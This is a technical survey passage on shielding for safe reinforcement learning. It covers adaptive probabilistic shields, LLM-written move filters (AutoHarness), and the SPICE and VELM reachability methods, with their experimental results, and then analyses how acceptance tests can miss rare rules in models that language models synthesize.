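Sometimes an engineer knows what could happen after each action but not how likely each outcome is. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) addresses this case by starting with a list of states and possible transitions, then estimating the transition probabilities while the agent trains. A synthesized program could supply the list, although Brorholt and colleagues don't use one.

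The method counts how often each outcome occurs. Every 1,000 episodes, it converts the counts into an interval for each outcome's probability, and PRISM computes a new shield from the intervals. A "robust" shield assumes the most dangerous probabilities in the intervals, and an "optimistic" one assumes the least dangerous. If the accident probability of an action lies between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, the robust shield blocks the action and the optimistic shield allows it. The intervals narrow as data accumulate, so the robust shield can allow more actions over time.

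By default, the shield is robust. It permits an action only if the agent can afterwards keep its chance of an accident over a 100-step look-ahead to at most 5%. If no action qualifies, it permits those whose chance of an accident is within one percentage point of the safest action's.

A very cautious shield can prevent the agent from collecting the data that would show an action to be safe. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent take a random action on 5% of its steps, chosen from all actions, including those the shield blocks. When the random actions also had to pass the shield, the agent missed better routes in two of the five test environments. Because the random actions are unshielded, the method doesn't guarantee safety during training and would be unsuitable where a single accident is unacceptable.

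Caution didn't always produce safer policies either. In a task where one aircraft had to avoid another, the robust shield favoured a mediocre route that the agent had explored well over better ones that it had rarely tried. With the default settings, the final policy had an 8.3% chance of an accident, above the 5% limit. The shield often had no action that met the limit, so it had to permit the least dangerous ones.

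The length of the look-ahead mattered a great deal in two other environments. In "crossroads", the agent chooses at the start between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, and then follows it for 100 steps. In "gravity", it visits checkpoints near a gravity well without falling in. The table gives the final policy's accident probability and average reward over 100 repetitions:

| Look-ahead in steps | Crossroads: accidents | Crossroads: reward | Gravity: accidents | Gravity: reward |
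|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40.1% | 9.57 | 47.1% | 24.61 |
| 25 | 40.1% | 9.57 | 21.5% | 22.16 |
| 75 | 40.1% | 9.57 | 6.9% | 13.55 |
| 100 | 0.0% | 5.12 | 4.0% | 8.27 |
| 200 | 0.0% | 5.12 | 1.5% | 1.24 |

At the crossroads, a shield with a look-ahead of 75 steps or fewer lets the agent take the dangerous road, and by the time the danger is within the look-ahead, the agent can no longer change roads. In "gravity", each increase in look-ahead makes the agent safer but reduces its reward. The engineer has to choose the look-ahead in advance and has no obvious way to tell from a synthesized program how far away the danger is.

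One of the estimation methods guarantees that, with a probability chosen in advance (90% in the experiments), all the true transition probabilities lie inside their intervals. The default method needs less data but has no such guarantee. Even this guarantee covers only transitions on the original list, and any other transition has probability zero by assumption.

That assumption fails for the defective track program. Its list gives cell 4 as the only outcome of moving right from cell 3. A single outcome must have probability 1, so the method has nothing to estimate and computes no interval for a slide into the drop. Repeated falls would not change this, because the published algorithm never adds transitions to the list.

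An unnecessary transition does much less harm than a missing one. If a cautious engineer listed a slide into the drop as a possible outcome of every move to the right, the robust shield would be very restrictive at first, but the interval for the slide's probability would shrink towards zero if the robot never slid. The robot would have to cross a cell 59 times without slipping to give 95% confidence that the slip rate there is below 5%. A language model that writes the list of outcomes should therefore include doubtful ones.

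### Filters that check one move at a time

Language models can also write a filter directly, without a world model. Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) developed this approach in *AutoHarness* because language-model agents often lose games by making illegal moves. In one chess competition, illegal moves caused 78% of losses by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small Google model.

Lou and colleagues had the same model write two Python functions for each game, one that proposes moves and one that checks whether a move is legal. The functions can work like a pre-shield, where the code lists legal moves and the language model chooses one. In the main experiments, they worked more like a post-shield. The language model proposed a move and the code checked it. If the move was illegal, the model got a warning and tried again.

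A tree search, similar to the one Lehrach and colleagues use for world models, improved the code whenever the game rejected a move. Training ended when every move was legal or the time ran out, after 14.5 rounds on average. The researchers then tested the code on 145 text games, many of them variants of the same game, with ten runs of 1,000 steps each, and every move was legal. With its filter, Gemini 2.5 Flash won 56.3% of its two-player matches against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and lost 38.2%.

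These test results show that a language model can write a reliable filter for a simple property, but they don't prove the filter correct, and a rare position outside the test runs could still expose an error. More importantly, legality is a much weaker property than safety. Whether a move is legal depends only on the current position, so the code never has to predict what happens next. In FrozenLake, one of the games, the player crosses ice with holes in it, and walking into a hole is a legal move that loses the game.

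Even a filter that also rejected any move straight into an unsafe state would allow "right" in cell 2 on the sloped version of the track. Blocking that move requires the safe region, and therefore a model of what happens next. Lou and colleagues deliberately leave out that model, which they consider unnecessarily hard to write for complex games.

Legality is also easier to learn than safety. A game rejects an illegal move at once, which shows the language model exactly which decision to correct, and the mistake does no harm. An accident may happen many steps after the decision that made it unavoidable, and outside a simulation it can do serious damage. The success of AutoHarness is therefore weak evidence that a language model could learn to write safety shields in the same way.

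### Predicting violations from an agent's own traces

ProbGuard looks further ahead than a legality filter by learning a Markov chain from traces of an agent's behaviour and using it to predict violations. It needs no list of environment rules, which makes it attractive for language-model agents whose environments are hard to describe in code.

A Markov chain has no separate actions, so it combines the environment's behaviour with the agent's habits. Suppose the traces contain 100 visits to cell 3. The robot waits on 60 of them and moves right on 40, and it falls 4 times, always after moving right. A Markov chain estimated from these counts gives a 4% chance of a fall at the next step. That may be a useful warning, but a shield needs the risk of each action to decide which one to block, and in these traces the risk is 10% for moving right and zero for waiting.

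The estimate also goes out of date when the agent changes. If the robot were retrained to move right on every visit, the chance of a fall would rise to 10%, while the chain would still give 4%. In a Markov decision process, the risk of each action doesn't depend on how often the agent chooses it. But both kinds of model depend on the traces, so if no fall has been recorded, simple counting gives it a probability of zero.

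## Building a shield from learned equations of motion

The `safe_region` function starts from a list of all states, but a system with continuous positions and speeds has no such list. An engineer can approximate one by dividing each variable into intervals. CartPole, a standard test problem in which a moving cart has to balance a pole, has four state variables: the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. With 100 intervals per variable, the grid has 100 million cells. With seven variables, it would have 100 trillion.

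A grid cell also stands for many states, and they don't all move to the same next cell. A grid model that follows only the midpoint of each cell misses some real transitions. One that includes every possible transition also allows sequences that no real state could follow, so the shield blocks more than it needs to. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) reports that dividing up such systems often greatly reduces precision and safety. Hamilton-Jacobi analysis, a classical way to compute safe regions for continuous systems, also scales poorly, because the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of state variables (Goodall, 2026, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*).

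SPICE (2022) and VELM (2024) avoid the grid by reasoning about formulas that cover whole ranges of states. Both learn these formulas from the agent's experience during training, so nobody has to supply the equations of motion.

### SPICE: a few steps ahead with a linear formula

*Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions* (Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig, 2022) describes a training cycle in which the agent first runs ten episodes in the true environment. A regression program then fits a piecewise linear model that predicts the next state from the current state and action. The policy trains on 70 simulated episodes in this model before the agent collects more real data. From the second cycle on, a shield built from the model checks every action the agent takes in the true environment.

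When the policy proposes an action, the shield replaces the fitted model with a single linear formula that is accurate near the current state *x* and action *u*:

```
next state = A·x + B·u + c + Δ        each entry of Δ lies between -ε and ε
```

The error margin ε covers the difference between this formula and the fitted model in the neighbourhood. The fitted model may also be wrong about the true environment, and the paper's safety theorem assumes a limit on that error.

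The shield then computes a *weakest precondition*, the least restrictive condition on a program's input that guarantees a given condition on its output. If the program adds 1 to *x* and the output has to be positive, the weakest precondition is *x* > −1. The condition *x* > 5 would also guarantee a positive output, but it would exclude other inputs that work. SPICE starts from the requirement that every state in the next few steps is safe. It works backwards through the linear formula one step at a time, assuming the worst error within the margin each time. This produces linear inequalities on the actions alone.

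Anderson and colleagues illustrate this with a car that has a speed limit of 1 and currently drives at 0.9. Each step adds 0.1 times the acceleration to the speed, plus an unknown error of at most 0.01 in either direction. For a horizon of two steps with accelerations a₀ and a₁, the inequalities are:

```
after one step:     0.9 + 0.1·a0 + 0.01            ≤ 1     so  a0 ≤ 0.9
after two steps:    0.9 + 0.1·a0 + 0.1·a1 + 0.02   ≤ 1     so  a0 + a1 ≤ 0.8
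```

Suppose the policy proposes an acceleration of 1. SPICE finds the permitted first action closest to the proposal using quadratic programming, a method for minimizing a squared distance subject to linear inequalities. The paper's answer is 0.8, which assumes the second acceleration can't be negative. If the car may brake, an acceleration of 0.9 followed by −0.1 satisfies both inequalities, and the shield would return 0.9. The car executes only the first action, and the shield repeats the calculation at the next step.

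Obstacles complicate the calculation because the safe states no longer form one simple region. In another of the paper's examples, a robot on a plane is safe if *x* is at least 2 or *y* is at most 1. The robot could be in either region at each of five steps, which gives 32 combinations. SPICE considers only the two in which the robot stays in the same region throughout, and solves one quadratic program for each. This rules out some safe routes, but the robot can still change regions where the two overlap.

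### How often SPICE failed

Anderson and colleagues tested SPICE on ten simulated control tasks with nine random seeds each and a horizon of five steps. They compared it with Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which learns without a model and limits violations only on average. The other comparison used the same learning algorithm as SPICE, but its shield relied on a neural safety critic, a network trained to predict the long-term danger of an action. The original critic's code was not available, so the team wrote its own version. The table gives safety violations during training:

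| Task | SPICE | Neural critic | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| obstacle2 | 1,861 | 1,773 | 5,592 |
| pendulum | 1,211 | 2,610 | 1,933 |
| car-racing | 1,169 | 1,047 | 2,047 |
| acc (adaptive cruise control) | 286 | 137 | 684 |
| road-2d | 41 | 64 | 103 |
| noisy-road-2d | 31 | 37 | 286 |
| mountain-car | 6 | 2,389 | 2,374 |
| obstacle | 2 | 124 | 708 |
| road | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| noisy-road | 0 | 0 | 0 |

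The paper reports that SPICE reduced violations by an average of 89% compared with CPO and 73% compared with the neural critic. These figures are geometric means of the ratios for each task. Most of the advantage over the critic comes from two tasks, mountain-car and obstacle. On the other six tasks with any violations, the critic had only about 9% more violations than SPICE by the same measure.

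The critic did better on acc, car-racing and obstacle2. Anderson and colleagues suggest this may be because the linear formula can approximate the environment poorly, and because a shield that looks five steps ahead misses dangers that develop more slowly. Short look-aheads caused the same problem in Brorholt and colleagues' crossroads environment.

Lengthening the horizon reduced violations on the obstacle task, but very long horizons increased them on acc, mountain-car and noisy-road-2d. The error margins add up with every step until no sequence of actions satisfies all the inequalities. SPICE then switches to a simple backup controller that can't always keep the system safe. A horizon of five steps worked reasonably well on most tasks.

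### VELM: fitting a formula and its error margin

In *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning by Reachability Analysis over Learned Models*, Wang and Zhu (2024) aim to cover the whole length of a task instead of a few steps. This requires a model that stays accurate far from the current state, so their system, VELM, first learns one by symbolic regression. Ordinary regression adjusts the numbers in a formula whose form is fixed in advance, while symbolic regression also searches for the form (*Data-driven Interpretable Hybrid Robot Dynamics*, 2025). VELM's formulas can contain the state variables, the action, constants, the four arithmetic operations, sine and cosine. The search tool, Operon, uses genetic programming, which repeatedly mutates and recombines candidate formulas and keeps those that fit the data best.

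For CartPole, VELM found the following equations. Here *x* and *v* are the cart's position and speed, θ and ω the pole's angle and angular velocity, *u* the control action, and a prime marks the value after one step:

```
x' = x + 0.02·v
θ' = θ + 0.02·ω
v' = v + 0.019·u - (0.001·u·sin(0.999·θ) + 0.001)·sin(θ) - 0.007·sin(2θ)
ω' = ω - (0.029·u + (0.001·v + 0.002·ω² + 0.001·ω - 0.02)·sin(θ))·cos(θ)
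       + 0.3·cos(θ - 1.58)
```

An engineer can check parts of this model by hand. The first two lines agree with physics, since each position changes by its speed times a fixed time step. The last term of the fourth line is close to 0.3·sin(θ), which describes gravity pulling a tilted pole further over. The match isn't exact because 1.58 is slightly more than π/2. As a result, a motionless, perfectly upright pole on a motionless cart starts to tip very slowly by itself in the model, while a real pole would stay up until something disturbed it.

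VELM covers such errors with a margin taken from the data. It calculates how far each recorded transition lies from the formula's prediction and uses the largest of these distances as ε. The model then predicts a range of next states:

```
F(s, a) = f(s, a) + [-ε, ε]
```

The same margin applies everywhere, including in states that are unlike any in the recordings.

### Reachable sets under a simple controller

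The next step is to compute a *reachable set*, the set of all states the system could be in after a given number of steps. Doing this for a neural policy is difficult over long horizons, so VELM trains a much simpler controller to imitate the policy. At each time step *t*, this controller's action is a linear function of the state, with its own coefficients for that step:

```
action = K(t)·s + b(t)
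```

Such a controller responds to the state it finds itself in, and this can keep errors from building up. The speed-limit example shows the difference. Suppose one driver plans in advance to accelerate by 0.5 for one step and then hold the speed at 0.95 with no further acceleration. Another driver follows the linear rule *a* = 9.5 − 10*v*, which corrects the speed back to 0.95 at every step. With an error of up to 0.01 per step, the possible speeds are:

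| Steps taken | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan fixed in advance | 0.94–0.96 | 0.93–0.97 | 0.92–0.98 | 0.89–1.01 |
| Linear rule | 0.94–0.96 | 0.94–0.96 | 0.94–0.96 | 0.94–0.96 |
| Linear rule, crude calculation | 0.94–0.96 | 0.92–0.98 | 0.88–1.02 | 0.32–1.58 |

The fixed plan could break the speed limit at the sixth step, while the linear rule never does. SPICE's inequalities resemble the fixed plan because they require one sequence of actions that works for every combination of errors. SPICE recalculates at every step, but each calculation leaves out the car's ability to react later.

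The last row of the table uses the same linear rule but treats speed and acceleration as independent ranges. It combines the highest speed with the strongest acceleration, even though the rule always brakes at high speed, so the calculated range grows quickly and raises a false alarm at the third step. To avoid this, VELM uses Flow\*, a reachability tool that represents each set by *Taylor models*. A Taylor model consists of a polynomial, which captures how the variables depend on each other, and a remainder interval. The sets may still be somewhat larger than necessary, but they include every state that the model allows.

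The simple controller has to imitate the neural policy and pass the safety check. VELM trains it to minimize the difference between its actions and the neural policy's, plus a penalty for the worst violation in any reachable set. The penalty's weight increases while any violation remains. Flow\*'s output doesn't show how to change the controller's coefficients to reduce a violation, so VELM adds and subtracts the same random noise from them and compares the results. Training ends when the imitation stops improving and every reachable set is safe.

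### When the neural policy may act

The neural policy still chooses the actions, as long as they keep the system inside the verified sets. At time *t*, VELM calculates the range of next states the proposed action could lead to. It allows the action if that whole range fits inside one of the reachable sets for steps 0 to *t* + 1. Otherwise, VELM finds the latest set that contains the current state and uses the linear controller's action for that set, which leads into the next set. Both papers prove that a violation can then occur only if the model's error exceeds its assumed limits.

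In an adaptive cruise control task, a car has to follow another car closely without hitting it. The neural policy accelerated to close the gap and, without the shield, would have braked too late and crashed. The shield made the car brake earlier, in some cases well before the end of the run, while it could still avoid a crash.

Staying inside the verified sets can be stricter than safety requires. In the speed-limit example with the linear rule, every verified set after the start is the range from 0.94 to 0.96. If the car drives at 0.95, VELM would allow only zero acceleration. It would block an acceleration of 0.3, even though the speed would stay at or below 0.99, which is legal. A wider range of starting speeds would produce larger sets. Training the linear controller to imitate the neural policy also helps, because it places the verified sets around the states that the neural policy tends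 to reach.

### What the experiments with VELM measured

Wang and Zhu compared VELM with SPICE and two other learning algorithms on ten simulated tasks, with five random seeds each. VELM had 99.7% fewer unsafe steps than SPICE. After the unprotected first round, it had almost no violations on any task. It earned about the same rewards as an algorithm that ignores safety, except on LALO20, a model of a molecular network that starts close to its unsafe states.

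The table shows how often each shield changed the policy's action, and how long VELM spent constructing shields during training:

| Task | VELM interventions | SPICE interventions | VELM shield construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 7% | 0% | 17 s |
| ACC | 23% | 78% | 57 s |
| Obstacle | 11% | 70% | 33 s |
| Obstacle2 | 26% | 34% | 437 s |
| Road2D | 3% | 18% | 62 s |
| CarRacing | 17% | 44% | 209 s |
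| CartPole | 12% | 81% | 177 s |
| CartPoleMove | 16% | 55% | 385 s |
| CartPoleSwing | 1% | 78% | 11 s |
| LALO20 | 49% | 79% | 808 s |

VELM intervened less often than SPICE on nine of the ten tasks, even though VELM's rule can block harmless actions. Wang and Zhu attribute SPICE's frequent interventions to its linear approximation, which is especially poor for strongly nonlinear systems such as CartPole. A low intervention rate is only good if the policy is also safe. SPICE almost never intervened on Pendulum, but pendulum was one of the tasks with more than a thousand violations in SPICE's own paper.

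The 99.7% figure comes from VELM's developers, who ran SPICE themselves. They describe SPICE's fitted model as a neural network, whereas Anderson and colleagues used a piecewise linear model, so the version of SPICE they tested may differ from the original. The tasks also seem to suit VELM. In the robot tasks, for instance, an obstacle is a region that the robot must not enter, and the equations of motion don't have to describe collisions.

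### Horizon, computing cost and the first round

SPICE guarantees at most that a safe sequence of actions exists for the next five steps. At the next step it needs a sequence that reaches one step further, and there may not be one. VELM's verified sets extend to the end of the task, so if the model is right, the linear controller always has a safe action until then. A robot that has to run indefinitely would need a set that it never has to leave.

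SPICE solves at least one quadratic program whenever the policy proposes an action, while VELM does most of its computing once for each new policy and afterwards only checks whether a predicted range fits inside a stored set. Constructing shields took about 28% of VELM's running time on average, and fitting formulas took about 9%. VELM saves some time by refitting the formulas only when a new transition falls outside the margin.

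Neither system protects the agent during the first round of data collection. The shield needs a model learned from data, so the agent begins with a random policy and no shield, and a real car could crash. Anderson and colleagues suggest starting from a cautious initial model and refining it as data arrive. An engineer could also collect the first data with a trusted controller, but those data would probably contain few dangerous states.

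### Later work

Goodall's shield addresses the constant error margin by using *Gaussian processes*, statistical models that give each prediction its own uncertainty, which is larger where data are scarce. Before the learned policy acts, the shield predicts what would happen if the system took the proposed action and then switched to a backup controller. It allows the action only if the predicted states stay safe, with high probability, until the system returns to an *invariant set*, a region that the backup controller never leaves. This can extend the guarantee beyond a fixed horizon, but somebody has to provide the backup controller and the invariant set in advance.

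By the end of training, Goodall's shield prevented all violations in all ten test environments. Some violations occurred early on, before the Gaussian processes had enough data for good uncertainty estimates. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with 11 observed variables, the shield intervened at every step. The robot earned exactly the maximum reward for not falling over, so it presumably stood still instead of hopping. Goodall concludes that the method depends heavily on a good backup controller and a large enough invariant set, which are hard to obtain for robots that make contact with the ground.

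Verifying safety over long horizons is difficult even when the equations are known exactly. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) computes reachable sets for decision-tree policies. On CartPole, it could verify ordinary trained policies for an average of only 63.8 out of 200 steps, and one policy with a nearly perfect reward for only 27. Some of these policies may be safe for longer, because the computed sets can include states that the system never reaches.

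VESPA improves a policy by tracing each unsafe set back to earlier states and starting new training episodes there. This raised the average on CartPole to at least 92.7 steps, although still no policy passed for all 200. On a second task, in which a car has to gather enough momentum to climb out of a valley, 53 of 60 runs ended with a proof that the car always reaches the goal in time. Verification is easier in VELM in one respect, because VELM only verifies a backup controller that it has trained to pass the check, whereas VESPA has to verify the policy that will actually act.

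### Motion that smooth formulas cannot express

Addition, multiplication, sine and cosine produce smooth curves, and division adds breaks only where a denominator is zero. VELM's formulas therefore can't contain an exact rule such as "if the ball touches the ground, reverse its speed". Suppose a ball is falling at 2 metres per second and keeps 80% of its speed when it bounces. If it starts 5 centimetres above the ground, after 0.02 seconds it is still falling, at about 2.2 metres per second. If it starts at 3 centimetres, it has already bounced by then and is rising at about 1.7 metres per second. A smooth formula can approximate this sudden change only by being very steep between the two heights.

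*Hybrid-time PINNs* (Tripathi and Raissi, 2026) studied a related problem by fitting curves to 50 noisy height measurements of a ball that bounced four times. A single smooth neural network fitted the measurements well, but its curve reached the ground only once and dipped more than 3 metres below it. With a separate network for each stretch between bounces, the method found all four bounces and estimated that the ball kept 80.03% of its speed at each bounce, compared with a true value of 80%. The user must specify the general form of the equations of motion and of the bounce in advance.

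Dry friction causes similar trouble. A heavy box doesn't move until the push exceeds a threshold, and then it suddenly slides. Contact between hard surfaces is difficult to learn, even for flexible neural networks. *Fundamental Challenges in Deep Learning for Stiff Contact Dynamics* (Parmar, Halm and Posa, 2021) varied only the stiffness of the contact in a simple simulated system and found that greater stiffness made the learned models much less accurate and less data-efficient.

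In a system with hysteresis, forces also depend on the system's history, so the same position and speed can lead to different forces. *A unified framework for equation discovery and dynamic prediction of hysteretic systems* (2025) handles this by adding a hidden memory variable and allowing absolute values in its formulas. VELM has neither, though an engineer could easily add absolute values to its list of operations. Keeping the reachable sets small would be harder, because a set that straddles a sudden change has to cover both outcomes.

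VELM's error margin can make up for a missing rule, but only if the data contain an example of what the rule describes. In a version of the icy track where the robot's position is a continuous number and the drop begins at 5, each push might normally move the robot 0.1 to the right, but 0.6 on a patch of ice around position 3. If the recordings include a push on the ice and the fitted formula is *x* + 0.1, the largest error is 0.5. The shield then has to allow for that error everywhere, so it keeps the robot well away from the drop even where the floor is dry.

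If the robot never pushed off on the ice during data collection, the formula fits every recorded transition and the margin is zero. Methods that detect sudden changes directly have the same limitation. In *Learning piecewise-smooth dynamical systems*, Murari, Budd and colleagues (2026) use jumps in the recorded velocities to find the boundaries between different kinds of motion. They point out that a boundary may not show up in the data if every recorded path stays on one side of it.

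## What an acceptance test certifies about the model

If none of the recorded runs crosses the ice, the recordings provide no reason to include it in either a fitted formula or a synthesized program, and both will pass a test against those recordings. If the runs are independent, the chance that none crosses the ice is easy to calculate.

### The chance of missing a rare event

A *critical event* is an event in the true environment that reveals a rule the program may lack. On the track, it is a slide from cell 3. Suppose each test run produces the critical event with probability *r*. One run misses it with probability 1 − *r*. The runs are independent, so the probabilities multiply:

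```
P(all N runs miss the event) = (1 - r)^N
```

Suppose the testers start the robot in cell 0 and let it take four random actions, choosing left, right or wait with equal probability. The robot slides only if it moves right all four times, so *r* = (1/3)⁴ = 1/81. The chance that 100 runs all miss the ice is (80/81)¹⁰⁰, or about 29%, and for 300 runs it is 2.4%. Whenever all the runs miss the ice, the defective program matches every recorded transition and gets a perfect score.

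Average accuracy barely reveals the defect even when a slide does occur. In random runs, one transition in 324 is a slide on average, so the defective program predicts 99.7% of transitions correctly. But under the policy "go right to cell 4, then wait", it makes a wrong prediction in every run.

The length of the runs matters too. With eight random actions per run, the robot slides in about 12% of runs. Fifty such runs take 400 actions in total, the same as a hundred short ones, but have only a 0.2% chance of missing the ice. The number of transitions in a test is a poor guide to how thorough it is.

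Only fresh runs count towards *N*. If a repair loop checks ten versions of a program against the same 100 runs, *N* is still 100.

### Testing on a second sample

Engineers often synthesize and accept a program on the same recordings. They could instead synthesize it from N₁ runs and accept it on N₂ new ones. The chance that both samples miss the critical event is then:

```
(1 - r)^N1 · (1 - r)^N2 = (1 - r)^(N1 + N2)
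```

With 100 runs for synthesis and 200 for acceptance, the chance of missing the ice is again 2.4%. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule*, proves that this is the probability of accepting a program whose synthesis runs never contained the event, assuming that the program lacks the rule whenever the synthesis runs lack the event, and that it fails the acceptance test exactly when the acceptance runs contain the event. A language model can also omit a rule that the synthesis runs contain, which adds to the chance of accepting a program without the rule.

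Moving runs from one sample to the other doesn't change the exponent. A separate sample helps because the repair loop can't tune the program to it. Aguilar Martín rescored 1,034 synthesized programs this way. Of the 650 with a perfect score on their own sample, 40 failed on a new sample of the same size. In 39 of those 40, every wrong prediction concerned the missing rule. Dong and colleagues likewise choose between candidate Atari programs using recorded transitions that they hold back from synthesis.

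A pass on a fresh sample is also informative when *r* is unknown. If random runs exposed an error with probability greater than ln(1/δ)/N, the program would pass N of them with probability less than δ. So if a program passes 100 fresh runs, we can conclude with 95% confidence that at most 3% of random runs would expose an error. The defective program is within that bound, because random runs expose its error only 1.2% of the time.

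In his earlier paper on board games, Aguilar Martín proves this bound for functions that infer hidden information, and the same argument works for transitions. He also gives a version for programs that were repaired on the test sample. That version is much weaker because it has to cover every program the loop might have written. For a program of 10,000 bits, a little over a kilobyte, the bound falls below 100% only after about 7,000 runs.

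Both versions apply to runs like those in the test. A trained policy can reach an error far more often than random actions do. On the track, a random tester picks any particular action with probability 1/3, so a policy can produce a given four-step route at most 3⁴ = 81 times as often. The policy "go right to cell 4, then wait" reaches this maximum because it slides every time. The testers would need about 4,850 clean random runs to show that no four-step policy meets an error more than 5% of the time. To show this for one particular policy, they would need only 60 clean runs of it.

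### A board game with a missing rule

Aguilar Martín measured how much an error of this kind harms a planner's performance. He used a small chess-like game from the work of Lehrach and colleagues, in which a player wins by capturing the opposing general on a 5 × 5 board. He added a rule that the player with more pieces wins if neither general has been captured after 100 moves.

This rule decided only 76 of 3,000 random games, or 2.5%, so there is a 36% chance that a sample of 40 random games includes none that it decides. Games between skilled players reach move 100 much more often. The paper estimates that the rule decides about half of them, although in one of its measurements only 27.5% reached move 100.

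In the main experiment, two planners played each other, both using Monte Carlo tree search with 600 simulations per move. One planned with the true rules and the other with a program that lacked the added rule. Such a program can pass the acceptance test with 100% transition accuracy, and it is right about at least 98% of the states its planner visits. Its planner still won only 40.4% of 2,400 games, counting draws as half a win. When both sides planned with the true rules, the figure was 49.5% over another 2,400 games.

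Aguilar Martín wrote the incomplete program for this experiment by hand, so that it differed from the true game in exactly one rule. He then repeated the experiment with programs that GPT-5.4-mini wrote from rules with the same omission. The added rule appeared in ten of the 20 samples, and none of the ten resulting programs passed. Nine of the other ten passed, and their planners won 34.5% of games, compared with a baseline of 49.9%. These programs may have had other faults as well, which would explain the larger loss. All 20 programs written from the complete rules passed, and their planners won 47.1% of games.

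The expected loss from relying on the test is the loss the missing rule causes times the chance that the test fails to detect the omission. For the handwritten program, that is 9.1 percentage points × 36%, or about 3.3 points. Doubling the test to 80 games would reduce it to about 1.2 points.

More examples did not lead the language models to discover the rule. Two sizes of GPT-5.4 wrote 120 programs from the incomplete description and samples of 40, 120 or 200 games, with new games after each failed attempt. All 120 programs lacked the rule, even though a first sample of 200 games almost always contained an example of it. Aguilar Martín then noticed that his error messages had left out the correct values. After he fixed the messages, the next 12 programs also lacked the rule. When the description included the rule, the language model implemented it correctly on the first attempt.

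Most missing rules would be easier to catch than this one. When the descriptions of three other small games were complete, every program either failed the test or was right about practically all the states that planners visited. For tic-tac-toe, Aguilar Martín checked all 5,478 reachable states and found no error that could affect play. He also tried six extra rules for Connect Four and the chess-like game, and the ones that strongly affected skilled play all came up in at least 12% of random games. He designed the 100-move rule to be rare and important, so the experiment shows that a program can pass the test and still lose, but not how often that happens in ordinary games.

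### Walls, stops and sticky patches

The second paper uses a continuous control task in which a cart travels along a line for 80 steps and can earn a small reward on the left or a large one on the right. A wall blocks the way to the large reward. At each step, the planner simulates a set of action sequences in its program and carries out the first action of the best one.

If the program leaves out the wall, the planner predicts that the cart will reach the large reward, so it drives the cart into the wall and keeps pushing until the episode ends. This happened in every episode at all seven wall positions that Aguilar Martín tried. With the wall at position 8, the planner earned 0.02 on average, compared with 17.77 when it planned with the true equations. Only about 1% of random runs hit that wall.

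In 300 simulated acceptance tests of 40 runs each, the wall-free program passed 66.7% of the time, close to the 66.2% predicted by the formula for missed events. With the wall moved to position 4, where random runs often hit it, the predicted and observed pass rates were both 0.3%.

GPT-5.4 and its smaller version then wrote programs for the cart from a description that gave the equations of motion but didn't mention the wall. Of 40 independent samples, 20 contained no contact with the wall. All 20 programs from those samples passed the acceptance test and left the cart pinned. The same happened in all 15 samples for a pendulum whose swing is limited by a hard stop.

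When the sample did contain a contact, the language models usually inferred the rule, unlike in the board game. Across both tasks, they wrote it exactly in 105 of 111 attempts. Many of these attempts shared random seeds, so they were not all independent. Every attempt succeeded for 50 of the 56 combinations of seed and task.

Of the six failures, two were programs with a narrow patch that fitted the recorded collisions but not others, and the test rejected both. The other four modeled the pendulum's stop correctly but added a second one that doesn't exist. All four passed on their own samples, and three also passed on a fresh sample, because no run in those samples entered the region where the second stop would have had an effect.

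Rules that depend on two coordinates were much harder. In the third task, an object moves across a plane with two circular sticky patches that stop it on contact. The language models never wrote the correct region in the 156 attempts where the samples included a contact. These attempts included variants with a square patch, a more explicit prompt with a larger budget, and a second model family. The most common mistake was to replace the circle with a straight boundary.

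The data were often good enough to find the circle, since an ordinary least-squares fit recovered its centre and radius from 12 of 20 samples. The language model recovered them from none, even when told in the prompt that the region was a circle. When also given the location, it found the radius in all 20, so its difficulty was in locating the region rather than in fitting a number.

In the main experiments with circular patches, the acceptance test caught these failures by rejecting every program whose sample contained a contact with either patch. It accepted four programs whose samples had missed both. An engineer can at least see from a failed synthesis that something is wrong, but gets no warning when the sample contains no contacts.

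A variant with a long strip instead of a circle shows that some errors can't be detected and don't matter. The object stops just before it enters the strip, so it is never inside. Of 20 programs from the larger model, 19 passed without describing the strip as a region. They treated entry correctly and were wrong only about positions inside it, which neither the real object nor the planner's simulation can reach.

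How much harm a missing rule does also depends on the planner. Aguilar Martín found no measurable loss on any of the tasks with a different planner, the cross-entropy method, apparently because its simulated routes crossed the missing boundaries less often. Aguilar Martín also tested a run-time fix that makes the original planner avoid places where a prediction has already failed.

### How code can hide a large error in a small region

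Smooth models have some protection against errors of this kind. A function has *Lipschitz constant* L if moving the input by a distance *d* changes the output by at most L·*d*. Suppose the true environment and the model both have Lipschitz constant L, and their predictions differ by η at some point. The difference between them can change by at most 2L per unit of distance. It therefore stays above a tolerance ε everywhere within this radius of the point:

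```
radius = (η - ε) / (2L)
```

In the continuous version of the track, a push moves the robot 0.1 on dry floor and 0.6 on ice, so a model without ice is wrong by 0.5 there. If L is 2 and the tolerance is 0.1, the radius is (0.5 − 0.1)/(2 × 2) = 0.1. The model's error must then exceed the tolerance along a stretch of floor at least 0.2 wide, and for a similar range of pushes. An error confined to a stretch 0.02 wide would require an L of at least 20.

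A program has no such limit, because a single `if` statement can change the outcome for a region of any width without affecting any other prediction. This makes code good at expressing walls and ice, but it also means a missing branch causes no small errors elsewhere that might alert a tester.

The theorem requires both the environment and the model to be smooth. If the real floor has a sharp-edged patch of ice, even a smooth model can be badly wrong on that patch alone, because the true motion changes abruptly at the edge. The protection is strongest for systems without contacts, hard stops or sudden switches.

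Even for smooth systems, an acceptance test covers only the places its runs visit. For the cart, Aguilar Martín calculated that a 40-run test would very probably reveal an error as large as the one the wall caused, provided L was at most 5.77 and the error lay in the region that random runs cover well. Only 1.9% of the misled planner's queries fell in that region.

He also replaced the wall with a smooth zone of extra drag. Random runs exposed this zone about as often as a wall in the same place (18% versus 14%). Leaving a mild version of the zone out of the program did not hurt the planner's performance, so this error did much less harm than leaving out the wall.

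### Beacon and errors about hidden information

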